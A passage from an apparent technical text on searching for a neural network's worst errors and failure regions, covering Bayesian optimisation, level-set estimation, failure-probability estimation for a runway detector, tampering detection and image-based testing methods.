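Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, ran the comparison that the 2018 paper lacks. They tested *world models*, networks that predict how an environment will change in response to an agent's actions. In their main experiment, the agent had to push a block to a target position in a simulator. The inputs were starting conditions, and the deviation was the distance between the predicted and simulated states. For each query, they ran the simulator with eight random seeds and averaged the four largest errors, with a penalty for runs that did not meet set activity requirements.

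The search domain contained 12,016 valid starting conditions, and each method had 64 queries per run. Bayesian optimisation with an upper confidence bound found a deviation of at least 1.60 in 26 of 64 runs, and random search did so in 7. Based on those 7 successes, we estimate that about 0.2% of the starting conditions gave a deviation that large. Random search would then need about 290 queries per run to match the success rate of Bayesian optimisation with 64, though an estimate from so few successes is rough.

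The advantage looks much smaller if we compare the deviations themselves. The largest deviation found in a run averaged 1.547 for Bayesian optimisation and 1.512 for random search, a difference of about 2%. That difference could justify the extra effort if it decides whether a model passes a test with a fixed limit of 1.60, but it would hardly change anyone's view of how wrong the model can be.

Shi and colleagues also found cases where Bayesian optimisation had no advantage. On a small grid of 431 combinations of starting conditions, random search found one of the worst 5% in 82.8% of runs with 32 queries. The formula above, with 0.95 in place of 0.99, predicts 81%. None of the other standard methods did better than random search. In four tests on models of Atari games, the best method was either random search or a search with an upper confidence bound.

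By contrast, when only the agent's starting position varied, Bayesian optimisation found one of the worst 2% in 87.5% of runs, again with 32 queries. By the same formula, random search would succeed in about 48%. The deviation probably changes gradually with the starting position, so each query helps the surrogate predict the deviation at nearby positions. Shi and colleagues caution that the models, tasks and error measures all differed between their tests, so the results do not show which of these determines when Bayesian optimisation helps.

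## Finding a region of bad inputs instead of one point

Each search described so far ends with a single worst input. A developer who wants to repair the model, or decide where people can rely on it, also needs to know how far the large errors extend around that input and whether they occur elsewhere. Gopakumar and colleagues claim that Bayesian optimisation favours broad peaks over narrow ones, which suggests that an ordinary search already helps with this.

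### Broad and narrow peaks

They compare two functions that both have their highest peak at an input x₀ and a lower peak elsewhere. The peak at x₀ is narrow in one function and wide in the other. If a search queries the same inputs on both functions, queries on the slopes of the peak at x₀ give lower values when the peak is narrow, and all other queries give the same values.

Gopakumar and colleagues conclude that the surrogate's mean, a weighted sum of the observed values, is lower near x₀ for the narrow peak, while its standard deviation is the same for both functions. The acquisition score near x₀ is therefore lower for the narrow peak, so the next query is less likely to go there. They expect this to hold as long as the measurement noise is small.

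The submitted draft presented this argument as the proof of a theorem. One NIPS referee objected that it covered only one example and only certain *stationary* kernels, which depend only on the separation between two inputs. With a periodic kernel, or one that behaves differently in different parts of the domain, the search is not guaranteed to avoid the narrow peak. The referee also said that standard searches eventually find such peaks, which is why other researchers had added features to avoid them. The published paper keeps the argument only as an example.

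The referee's evidence came from robots that learn to grasp unfamiliar objects. In *Unscented Bayesian Optimization for Safe Robot Grasping* (2016), Nogueira, Martinez-Cantin and colleagues pointed out that some of the best grasps a search finds can be very sensitive to small deviations, so that a slight error in moving the hand makes them bad.

The argument also has a gap that the referee did not mention, and it affects even the squared exponential kernel used in the 2018 experiments. Lower observations are certain to lower the surrogate's mean only if every weight in the sum is positive, and some weights can be negative. With a length scale of 0.5 and exact queries at 0.3 and 0.7, the predicted deviation at x = 1 is

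1.19 × f(0.7) − 0.49 × f(0.3)

Suppose both functions reach 1 at x = 1. If the wide peak has values of 0.5 and 0.8 at the two queried inputs, the surrogate predicts 0.71 at x = 1. If the narrow peak has values of 0.1 and 0.75, the surrogate predicts 0.84 because it extrapolates the steeper slope. The search is therefore more likely to go to the narrow peak here.

A narrow peak is still easier to miss because fewer queries land on it, but this effect fades as the number of queries grows. The regret bound that Gopakumar and colleagues rely on implies that, for the functions it covers, the search eventually gets close to the highest value however narrow the peak is.

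Whether missing a narrow peak matters depends on the purpose of the search. Suppose a model's error reaches 0.9 in a tiny zone and 0.6 across a tenth of the domain. The broad region is the better place to collect new training data, but a user who needs to know the largest error would get 0.6 instead of 0.9 if the search missed the tiny zone. Gopakumar and colleagues suggest that users who often end up at narrow peaks could switch to a method designed to avoid them, such as Nogueira and colleagues' method. Switching would make a search for the largest error less reliable.

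Even when the search does settle on a broad peak, it returns only one input and does not show where the region ends.

### Level sets

*Level set estimation* maps the region directly. The user chooses a threshold h, and the task is to determine which inputs in the search domain have a deviation above h. *High Dimensional Level Set Estimation with Bayesian Neural Network*, by the same four authors as *ALT-MAS*, uses the term "algorithmic assurance" in this sense.

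The paper distinguishes two ways of setting the threshold:

- In an *explicit* level set, the user fixes h in advance. For example, the metallurgist might ask for all mixtures on which the network's error exceeds 0.4.
- In an *implicit* level set, h is a fraction of the unknown maximum, such as 80% of the largest deviation in the domain.

An explicit threshold suits a user who knows how much error is tolerable. An implicit threshold can identify the worst part of the domain when no tolerance is available, but it depends on the maximum, which the search has yet to find. If the true maximum is 1 and the current estimate is 0.6, a threshold of 80% of the maximum is 0.48 instead of 0.8, and the region will be too large. An estimate that is too high can leave the region empty.

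### Querying near the boundary

A search for the maximum makes many of its queries near the top of the peak. When the goal is to find a level set, those queries add little once the whole area is clearly above the threshold. The useful queries are at inputs whose values could still be above or below it.

*Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* (Bryan, Schneider and colleagues, 2005) compared several ways of choosing these queries. One was to query the input whose classification is most uncertain, the one whose probability of lying above the threshold is closest to one half. Once this search finds a point near the boundary, it keeps choosing points next to it and leaves the rest of the domain unexplored. Querying where the surrogate's variance is highest avoids this, but spreads queries over the whole domain, with many at the edges.

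Their *straddle* rule combines the two aims:

straddle(x) = 1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − h|

The score is high where the surrogate is uncertain and its prediction is close to the threshold. It is negative when the 95% interval around the prediction lies entirely on one side of h. With a threshold of 0.5, the straddle rule and the upper confidence bound rank these three inputs differently:

| Input | μ | σ | UCB, β = 2 | Straddle |
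|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known peak | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.10 | −0.20 |
| Near the boundary | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Unexplored area | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.19 |

A search for the maximum would query the known peak next, but the straddle rule gives that point the lowest score because the surrogate already places it above the threshold with near certainty.

Bryan and colleagues counted how many queries each rule needed to classify 99% of test points correctly for a function of two variables, and 95% for a function of four:

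| Rule | Two variables | Four variables |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 617 | 6,254 |
| Most uncertain classification | more than 10,000 | 6,121 |
| Highest variance | 207 | 2,320 |
| Straddle | 106 | 1,265 |

The straddle rule needed about half as many queries as the variance rule and about a fifth as many as random sampling. The table also shows that the task grows quickly with the number of variables. If we divide each variable's range into ten parts, a boundary across a two-variable domain passes through roughly 10 cells, while one across a seven-variable domain, like that of the alloy network, passes through roughly a million. Bryan and colleagues also ran several hundred thousand simulations to map which values of seven cosmological parameters fit measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. A few hundred queries can therefore give only a coarse map of a seven-variable region,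 unless the deviation is very smooth or depends mainly on a few variables.

The number 1.96 in the straddle rule is a convention. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) replaces it with a random multiplier, the square root of a draw from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The multiplier averages 1.25 and exceeds 1.96 in about 15% of rounds, so the rule usually queries closer to the boundary and occasionally explores more widely. The multiplier's distribution does not depend on the number of rounds or candidate inputs, so the user doesn't have to set a schedule.

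Other rules look one step ahead, such as one in *Multi-Objective Coverage via Constraint Active Search* (2026) that maximises the expected increase in the volume of the estimated level set. The choice of rule may matter less than the 2005 results suggest. In *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025) tested several rules on noisy two-variable functions and on measurements of impurities in silicon ingots. No rule, including their own, did significantly better than querying where the variance is highest. Noise may be one reason, because it keeps many inputs near the boundary hard to classify whichever rule is used.

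### A neural network as the surrogate

*High Dimensional Level Set Estimation with Bayesian Neural Network* replaces the Gaussian process with a *Bayesian neural network*, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Ha and colleagues approximate this distribution with *dropout*. On each pass, they switch off a random selection of the network's units, so repeated passes over the same input give different outputs. They use the spread of these outputs to estimate the uncertainty.

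They train this network to predict the size of the deviation instead of only whether it exceeds h. If h is close to the maximum, the deviation exceeds it at only a few inputs, and a classifier trained on those labels would tend to misclassify them.

To choose queries, Ha and colleagues score how much information an input's class (above or below h) would give about the network's weights. The score is

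entropy of the class − average entropy of the class once the weights are fixed

*Entropy* measures uncertainty, here on a scale from 0 to 1 bit. In their approximation, each pass with fixed weights places the input definitely above or below h, so the second term is always zero. The score is therefore the entropy of how the passes split between above and below h. It is 1 bit if they split evenly, 0.47 if they split 90–10, and 0 if they all put the input on the same side.

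Bryan and colleagues found that this same rule, used with a different surrogate, could get stuck at one part of the boundary. The good results that Ha and colleagues report are therefore probably due more to the neural network than to the rule for choosing queries.

When the threshold is implicit, the method queries the input whose value would have the most uncertain effect on the size of the estimated region. This one criterion covers both unknowns, because the size depends on the maximum and on the inputs near the threshold.

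### The DeepPerf tests

Ha and colleagues tested both versions on DeepPerf, a neural network that predicts the performance of configurable software from its settings. One dataset had 14 settings and 3,456 configurations, and the other had 33 settings and 13,485 configurations. The true performance of every configuration was already recorded, so they could check the finished maps against it. They set the threshold so that DeepPerf's error was acceptable on 80% of the configurations.

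They scored each map by its *F1 measure*, which combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of inputs placed in the set that really belong there, and *recall* is the share of inputs in the true set that the map includes. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 inputs are bad, and a map marks 180 as bad, 150 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.83, its recall is 0.75, and its F1 is 0.79. A map that marks every input as good would be 80% accurate, but its F1 for the bad set would be 0.

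F1 gives equal weight to false alarms and missed bad inputs, which is a drawback for assurance. A map with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has the same F1 as one with the values reversed, but the first misses 40% of the bad inputs and the second only 10%. A user concerned with safety therefore needs the recall on the bad set reported separately.

The Bayesian neural network had a higher F1 than the Gaussian process methods on both datasets, with either kind of threshold. With an explicit threshold, it beat the straddle rule by a wide margin. It did so even though it selected queries in large batches, 330 at a time for the dataset with 33 settings, while most of the other methods could update after every query, which should have given them an advantage. Each result comes from only three repetitions.

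Ha and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that Gaussian processes do better than Bayesian neural networks up to about ten input variables, and worse above that. Their evidence for the lower range comes from two simple functions, with two and three variables.

*High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions*, by Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues (2026), casts doubt on both halves of the rule. It comes from the same university and shares a co-author, Sunil Gupta, with both the 2018 and the neural-network papers. Ngo and colleagues found that the neural network did significantly better than the straddle rule on two other functions of two variables. They think the earlier functions were poor tests because the straddle rule needs only a few points to map them.

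For many variables, Ngo and colleagues return to Gaussian processes but fit them locally. Their method maintains a set of boxes, called *trust regions*, and repeats these steps:

1. Move each box so that its centre is at the input predicted to be closest to the threshold.
2. Enlarge the box if the range of values inside it seems to straddle the threshold, and shrink it if not.
3. Replace any box that becomes too small with a new one where the straddle score, computed from a surrogate for the whole domain, is highest.
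4. Query the input with the highest straddle score inside any of the boxes, using each box's own surrogate.

This method had a higher F1 than the neural network on the DeepPerf dataset with 33 settings. It took an average of 11.5 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 661 minutes on three for the neural network. So the number of variables alone does not determine which surrogate is better.

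The method was not always the best, however. At the end of the search, the neural network was ahead on a ten-variable function. The plain straddle rule was best on a vehicle-design problem with 124 variables, where the set above the threshold made up only 3.3% of the domain, compared with 20% or more in most of the other tests. A good model's bad regions are likely to be small, so success on a set that fills a fifth of the domain is weak evidence that a method will find them.

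### When each query gives only a pass or a fail

The Gaussian process methods above assume the deviation is continuous, as *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) points out. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) designed a method for cases where a query shows only whether the model failed.

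The method first turns each outcome into a number that a Gaussian process can fit. It assigns each failure a probability slightly below 1 and each pass a probability slightly above 0, for example 0.99 and 0.01. It then fits the Gaussian process to the log-odds of these probabilities, which are 4.6 and −4.6 in this example. To make a prediction, it converts the predicted log-odds back into a probability of failure. Far from every query, the predicted log-odds return to zero, which means a failure probability of one half. The predicted boundary is where the probability crosses one half.

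This treats every outcome as an exact measurement. *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes an alternative that treats each yes-or-no answer as a random draw whose probability depends on a hidden function. Its example is an experiment on which images a person cannot tell apart from a reference image. This approach would also suit an expert who can only say whether a prediction is acceptable and sometimes gives inconsistent answers.

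Moss and colleagues also require an *operating likelihood*, p(x), which describes how often each input occurs in use. In each round, they make three queries, each with a different acquisition rule. If g(x) is the predicted failure probability and σ(x) the surrogate's uncertainty, the rules are:

- *Explore.* Query the input with the highest σ(x), weighted by the operating likelihood.
- *Refine the boundary.* Query the input with the highest g(x)(1 − g(x)) + 0.1σ(x), again weighted by the likelihood. The product g(1 − g) is largest when g is one half, so it peaks on the predicted boundary.
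- *Sample the failure region.* Find the inputs where g(x) + 0.1σ(x) is at least one half, and draw one at random in proportion to its likelihood.

For exploration and boundary refinement, the weight is p(x) raised to the power 1/(αt), where t is the round and α sets how fast the weighting fades. If α is 1, an input 1,000 times less likely than another gets 1/1,000 of the other's weight in the first round and half of the other's weight in the tenth. The search therefore starts with common inputs and covers rare ones later.

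To see what each rule contributes, the team ran them separately and together on a problem with two separate square failure regions and a known failure probability. Each version had 90 queries, and the results are averages over five runs:

| Rules used | Queries that found a failure | Relative error in failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | 4% | 4.4% |
| Refine the boundary | 41% | 94% |
| Sample the failure region | 71% | 22% |
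| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

Boundary refinement alone did very badly because it can stay at the first failure region it finds. Sampling the failure region found the most failures but gave a poor estimate of their overall probability. Exploration alone estimated the probability almost as well as all three rules together, and with only five runs the gap between 4.4% and 3.6% may be due to chance. The combination's clearer benefit was finding seven times as many failures as exploration did, including ones much more likely to occur in use.

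*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) also uses a search rule that encourages diverse failures, to keep the search from getting stuck in one failure region. On a two-variable test problem, the search found both failure regions. In a driving simulation with a budget of 100 queries, starting with 50 points gave more failures, and more varied ones, than starting with 5, 10 or 20.

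### The runway detector

Moss and colleagues applied their method to a neural network that an automatic landing system uses to find the runway in images from an aircraft's front camera. A flight simulator produced the images. The search varied the angle of the approach (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). A failure was an image in which the network missed the runway.

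The operating likelihood for the angle was a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. The likelihood for the distance increased towards the runway, because detection matters more there.

The search ran for 333 rounds, or 999 queries, and found 571 failures in several separate regions. To estimate the failure probability, the team divided the domain into a grid of 500 by 500 points and calculated

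sum of p(x) over points where the surrogate predicts failure / sum of p(x) over all points

The result was 0.0058, or about 6 failures in 1,000 uses. The estimate settled after just over 400 queries.

Drawing 999 inputs at random from the operating likelihood would produce only about 6 failures on average. An estimate from so few failures would have a standard error of about 40%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 17,000 queries. The runway detector's true failure probability is unknown, so the accuracy of the 0.0058 estimate is too. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method's average relative error after 999 queries was below 1%. On two of these, evenly spread or random queries gave errors of 17% to 58% with the same surrogate.

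Moss and colleagues write that the method supplements the evidence for certifying an autonomous cargo aircraft with the US aviation regulator. The failure regions help with this because they show which approach angles and distances need more training data or further checks.

### From the worst error to the chance of failure

Weighting inputs by how likely they are in operation measures how often the model will fail in use, rather than how wrong it can be. The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose model A fails on 10% of the domain, but only 0.1% of real inputs fall there, while model B fails on 1% of the domain, which receives 5% of real inputs. B then fails 50 times as often as A in use, even though its bad region is a tenth of the size.

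This weighting addresses the objection that the worst case is often just an outlier. But it can also hide a rare disaster, because missing the runway on an improbable approach adds almost nothing to the failure probability. A pass-or-fail outcome also ignores how severe each failure is. *ProEval* (2026), a framework for evaluating generative AI, therefore uses one surrogate to estimate both the average score over typical inputs and the set of inputs whose error exceeds a threshold.

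The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed likelihood, as Moss and colleagues stress. Suppose a runway detector failed at every approach angle above 5 degrees. If angles were normally distributed with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5, it would fail on 0.003% of approaches. If the standard deviation were 1 degree, it would fail on 2.3%, about 700 times as many, even though the failure region is the same.

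Even with a good record of past inputs to the alloy network, a likelihood based on alloys already in production would give too little weight to the mixtures that a search for the strongest alloy tends to pick, whose strength the network overestimates. The unweighted map is more useful here because it can stay the same when the network's use changes.

### Reporting a region

A useful report of a bad region begins with the threshold and the reason for choosing it. The same surrogate can produce maps for other thresholds, but they will be less precise because a straddle search concentrates its queries around one threshold. If the user is unsure which threshold is right, they should choose two or three before the search and divide the queries among them.

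The report should also show where the boundary is uncertain. A standard method classifies an input as above the threshold h if μ(x) − βσ(x) > h, below it if μ(x) + βσ(x) < h, and undecided otherwise. For example, if the surrogate puts 3% of permitted mixtures above an error of 0.4 and 90% below it, the other 7% are undecided, and the bad region probably covers between 3% and 10% of the domain. Averaging each input's probability of lying above the threshold gives a single estimate of this share.

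Ishibashi and colleagues provide a way to judge such a map without knowing the true answers. They label each input as above the threshold, below it or within a chosen margin around it, whichever is most probable. If all the labels are correct, the map's F1 for the bad set is at least

2A / (2A + U)

where A is the number of inputs labelled as above and U the number within the margin. With 3% above and 7% within the margin, the guaranteed F1 is only 0.46, even though the map gives a definite answer for 93% of the domain. The undecided part is small compared with the domain but more than twice the size of the region of interest.

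The chance that all the labels are correct is much lower than the confidence in any one of them. Ishibashi and colleagues bound the chance of at least one mistake by adding up the chances of a mistake at each input. With 10,000 inputs and a 0.01% chance of a mistake at each, the sum is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. A report should state whether its confidence level applies to each input separately or to all inputs together.

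Like a reported maximum, the share of the domain that a bad region fills means little without the range of every input. If the range of all seven elements in the alloy problem were doubled and the model were accurate on every added mixture, a bad region that filled 10% of the domain would fill only 0.08%, even though the region itself had not changed. Listing the range of each element within the bad region avoids this problem and shows the metallurgist which mixtures to check with the simulator.

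## Images and other inputs with many dimensions

The alloy network has seven inputs, but even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. A user could run the same search with every pixel value as a variable, but in practice distance, computing time and jumps in the deviation cause problems for the Gaussian process.

### Why a plain search struggles with raw pixels

In a space with thousands of variables, two random inputs are almost never close enough for measuring the deviation at one to help predict it at the other. *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization* (2021) illustrates this by showing that the distances between 10,000 random points bunch together as the number of variables grows.

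If every variable runs from 0 to 1, the squared distance between two random inputs averages one sixth of the number of variables. That is 1.2 for the alloy network and 512 for the photograph. Under a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.5, the correlation at that distance is about 0.1 for the alloys and 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for the photograph, so a query on one random photograph gives no useful information about another.

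Part of the difficulty with many dimensions comes from a bad default length scale. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, made the expected length scale grow with the number of variables. With that change, the standard method clearly beat specialised ones on several common high-dimensional problems. According to *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025), an unsuitable initial length scale can make the likelihood so flat that the fitting procedure has no slope to follow.

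Longer length scales do not make pixel distances informative, however. Raising the length scale from 0.5 to 10.5 brings the typical correlation between two random photographs back to about 0.1, but nearly all pairs then fall between 0.09 and 0.11. The correlation between two random alloys ranges from about 0.01 to 0.5. The surrogate can therefore distinguish old alloys that resemble a new one from those that don't, but it treats all the old photographs as about equally relevant to a new photograph.

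*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) takes smoothness to its extreme with a linear kernel, which models the function as a tilted plane. A plane over a box is always highest at a corner. In a search over pixels, that corner would be an image in which every pixel is fully black or fully white.

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how much two images differ in content. If a handwritten 1 is a white stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels long, moving it 2 pixels to the right changes 80 pixels, a distance of 8.9, while erasing it changes only 40, a distance of 6.3. The kernel therefore treats the blank image as more like the original than the shifted digit. Text has the same problem when the input is a list of word counts, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are then the same point.

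More variables usually require more queries, and the time needed to fit the surrogate grows with the cube of the number of queries. Fitting 10,000 queries therefore takes 125,000 times as long as fitting 200. A classifier's label can also flip between two images that look identical. A smooth surrogate can follow such a jump only with a length scale too short to be useful elsewhere.

The usual way out is to search over a shorter list of numbers, u, and generate the input from it: x = G(u). The search then maximises f(G(u)), and

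max f(G(u)) ≤ max f(x)

where the maximum on the right covers the whole search domain. Suppose G rotates a photograph. If the model's error never exceeds 0.2 at any angle but reaches 0.9 when there is dirt on the lens, a perfect search over angles returns 0.2. A large error found this way is real, as long as the generated input is a fair test. A small one says nothing about inputs that G cannot produce, and extra queries do not help.

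### Searching named conditions

The simplest G is a program that applies a few meaningful settings, such as the shear and rotation in the 2018 digit test or the approach angle and distance in the runway test. The settings can also be words. In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) audited AirTrack, a system that detects other aircraft in camera images to help prevent collisions. They described each scene by time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather, which gave 1,440 combinations.

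In each round, a language model proposes one word per category to describe a scene that it predicts will cause a failure. A program turns these words into an input, runs the system under test and records a pass or a fail. It also converts each word into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for words with related meanings. A separate Gaussian process for each category learns from these embeddings which words are associated with failures. In a fixed share of rounds (10% in the tests), the Gaussian processes select the scene instead of the language model.

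The language model contributes general knowledge, such as that fog and heavy rain may cause similar trouble, and the Gaussian processes keep track of what the audit has already tried. In the aircraft test, the audit found failures faster with these overrides than with random ones, and found many more than the language model did alone. Giving the language model direct access to the surrogates' uncertainty worked significantly worse than either kind of override. Martin and colleagues think one reason is that the language model could choose scenes it had already tried.

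Another test used known faults. A small network learned to name the digit and colour in an image from training data that left out every 7, every cyan digit, or ten of the 100 possible digit-colour pairs, chosen at random. The audit did much better on the missing digit and the missing colour than on the random pairs. One would expect this, because it used separate surrogates for digits and colours, which can learn that cyan often fails but cannot represent a fault confined to green 4s. In aviation, a detector that fails only in fog over tall mountains would have the same kind of fault.

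Nobody had to label the test images by hand. For the digits, the dataset supplied the digit's label and the program applied the colour. For the aircraft, OpenAI's GPT-4o made background images from templates based on a dataset of real flights. The team then animated these images with aircraft tracks taken from real videos. The inserted track gives the aircraft's position, although Martin and colleagues do not specify what counted as a detection. A failure could also come from an oddity in the generated image rather than from the weather it shows. Of the 1,440 combinations, 216 pair a clear sky with heavy rain, snow or a thunderstorm, so some failures may occur in scenes that no pilot will encounter.

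*AutoODD* looks for failures rather than the largest error. Because each scene is scored only as a pass or a fail, the audit cannot rank an aircraft missed at close range above one missed at the edge of visibility. Martin and colleagues state that the overrides guarantee coverage of all the combinations, but this depends on how the overrides choose scenes. They describe the overrides in one place as picking the scene most likely to fail and in another as picking the most uncertain one, and a rule that keeps returning to known failures might not cover every combination. At one minute per image, testing one image of each of the 1,440 combinations would take a day and would guarantee that coverage. Even then, dirt on the lens or a second aircraft would remain untested, because no category describes them.

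### Searching the latent space of a generative model

When nobody can list the relevant conditions, a generative model can learn G from examples. A *variational autoencoder* consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its *latent code*, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training also keeps the distribution of codes close to a bell curve centred on zero, so a code between those of two real images usually decodes to a plausible image. The search chooses a code, decodes it, and measures the deviation on the resulting image.

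The reduction can also be linear. *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Bayesian Optimization* (Long, Cartis and Fink Shustin, 2025) studies nonlinear alternatives. The difference matters for images because averaging the pixels of an upright 7 and a tilted 7 overlays the two digits, whereas a good decoder can produce a single 7 at an intermediate angle.

*Detection of Compromised Models Using Bayesian Optimization* (Kuttichira, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses a latent space to detect whether a model has been altered. A developer trains a model and sends a copy to a cloud service. An intruder may change the copy on the way, or the provider may compress it to save resources. The developer's copy is the gold standard, and the cloud copy is the model under test. The method looks for a *sensitive sample*, an input on which the two copies give different answers.

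Ordinary inputs are inefficient for checking whether a model has been altered. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (2023) points out that a small change to a model leaves most of its predictions the same, and that cloud services usually charge for each query. The developer also has to choose the sample without knowing what the intruder changed, so the search can't use the deviation between the original and altered models.

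A common substitute is to look for the input at which the output depends most strongly on the model's weights, θ:

maximise ‖∂A(x)/∂θ‖

A small change in the weights changes the output by at most about this sensitivity times the size of the change. If an intruder shifts the weights by a total of 0.01, the output changes by at most about 0.05 for an image with a sensitivity of 5, and 0.5 for one with a sensitivity of 50. The actual change can be smaller, because some shifts in the weights may have little effect on that image.

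*VerIDeep* (2018) introduced sensitive samples for neural networks and made them by slightly altering ordinary inputs. This local search can stop at the best image near its starting point. Kuttichira, Gupta and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on the developer's data and ran Bayesian optimisation over its codes, so their search can move between very different images. In their published code, they compare the detection rate, which is the share of tampered models a sample exposes, for a random training image, a sample from *VerIDeep*'s local search, and a sample from their own method.

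Phan-Trong, Tran-The and Gupta (2023) ran a similar test with a different search method in *NeuralBO*. They made 1,000 tampered copies of a digit classifier by adding random noise to every weight, which lowered the accuracy from 93% to 87.7%. Instead of using an autoencoder, they shrank the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 7 by 7, searched over those 49 numbers for the most sensitive images, and enlarged the results. A set of these images detected a tampered copy if the copy labelled at least one of them differently from the original model. Sets of eight images detected nearly 90% of the copies, more than sets from the other optimisers they tried.

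A comparison with random images would have been useful, and the fall in accuracy allows a rough one. Accuracy fell by 5.3 percentage points, so at least 5.3% of the test images changed label. Eight random test images would therefore detect a typical tampered copy at least 35% of the time, and 43 would detect it at least 90% of the time. So the sensitive samples saved at most about 35 queries in this test. If the tampering had changed only 0.1% of the labels, reaching 90% would take about 2,300 random images, and good sensitive samples would save far more queries.

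*Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, which describes the same approach as *VerIDeep*, reports a detection rate above 99.95% on its own set of attacks. Its attacks and models differ from those used to test Bayesian optimisation, so this rate does not show that local search is better. Local search does have an advantage here that it lacks in most deviation searches, because the developer owns the original model and can compute how its sensitivity changes with every pixel. Repeating the local search from many starting images would reduce the risk of stopping at a poor peak and make it a harder baseline to beat.

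Detecting tampering is easier than finding the largest deviation between the two copies, because one changed label is enough. The images most likely to change label are those on which the original model was undecided. If its probabilities for 4 and 9 were 0.51 and 0.49, a tiny change in the weights could make 9 the more likely label. That change of label proves that someone changed the model, but it does not show how badly the altered copy can behave.

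Searching a decoder's latent space for the largest deviation can miss a hidden trigger. An intruder could train the copy to misread any digit with a small white square in one corner. The largest deviations would then be on images with the square, which a decoder trained on clean digits would probably never generate. A sensitive sample might still expose the altered weights. Shrinking an image to 7 by 7 pixels has a similar limitation. Each of those pixels stands for a block of 4 by 4 in the original, so the search cannot find a fault that depends on finer detail.

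Compromise detection also avoids a labelling problem that most latent searches face, because the original model can label any image the decoder produces. When the target is the truth about the image, newly generated images have no labels, so a person has to decide what each one shows, if anything.

### Changing the surrogate

A search can also keep all the variables and replace the Gaussian process, as the level-set searches with Bayesian neural networks did. Phan-Trong and colleagues fit an ordinary neural network to the observed values. They estimate its uncertainty from how its output depends on its weights, then choose the next query by Thompson sampling. On most of their artificial functions, which had 10 to 100 variables, their method beat Gaussian process searches over 2,000 queries.

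The method's computing time grows in proportion to the number of queries rather than its cube, but it also needs a large fixed amount of computation. Its uncertainty formula uses a matrix with one row and one column for each weight in the surrogate. The surrogate for 49 pixels has 25,000 weights, so the full matrix is as large as a Gaussian process's after 25,000 queries. For a photograph with 3,072 values, the same design would have about 1.5 million weights and a matrix with over two trillion entries. This may be why the search was limited to 49 pixels, even though the method is meant for images.

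Using a neural network as the surrogate does not by itself exclude any inputs from the search. But a few thousand queries leave almost all of a domain with thousands of dimensions unsearched, so the user relies on how well the network extrapolates.

### Limiting the changes to an image

Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, start from real images and restrict how the search can alter them. Their program, BayesWarp, works on one starting image, or *seed*, at a time:

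1. Compute a *saliency map*, which scores how strongly each pixel affects the prediction, and keep the top 10% of pixels.
2. Draw boxes around these pixels, merge boxes that overlap or lie close together, and limit the total area to 60% of the image.
3. Lay a coarse grid over the boxes. Each cell has one number, which brightens or darkens that part of the image, with smooth transitions between cells.
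4. Choose a wrong class and search for grid values that make the model prefer it.
5. When the budget for that class runs out, return to the seed and try the next class.

The grid has 1 cell for handwritten digits, 4 for small photographs and 16 for large ones, which have 150,528 pixel values each. The surrogate is a sparse Gaussian process with 64 to 256 representative points, so it can handle thousands of queries. To choose each change, the program draws 32 random candidates and takes the one with the highest upper confidence bound.

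The score avoids the jump in the label by using probabilities. If p_t is the model's probability for the chosen wrong class and p_o its probability for the original class, the score is

λp_t − (1 − λ)p_o, where λ = p_t/(p_t + p_o)

Duan and colleagues' formula simplifies to p_t − p_o. They present λ as an adaptive weight that gradually shifts the emphasis from one class to the other, but its only effect is to make the score a plain difference. The score is still sensible, because it rises smoothly as the model's output moves towards the wrong class and is positive once the model ranks that class above the original.

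They tested two networks on each of three collections: MNIST digits, small photographs from CIFAR-10 and large photographs from ImageNet. Each collection supplied 100 correctly classified training images as seeds, and every method could make 10,000 changes per seed. The three rival methods, ADAPT, NSGen and SUNTest, choose changes according to which of the network's internal units they activate. Duan and colleagues also ran BayesWarp without the boxes, and with random changes in place of the Bayesian search. The table gives the number of failures, to the nearest ten, for the version that generally found the most:

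| Network | Images | BayesWarp | Best rival | Without boxes | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | MNIST | 3,190 | 1,820 | 1,930 | 160 |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 3,830 | 1,650 | 2,090 | 190 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 4,750 | 4,120 | 2,580 | 240 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 5,260 | 4,090 | 3,110 | 260 |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 5,750 | 4,630 | 2,690 | 290 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 5,600 | 4,390 | 2,910 | 280 |

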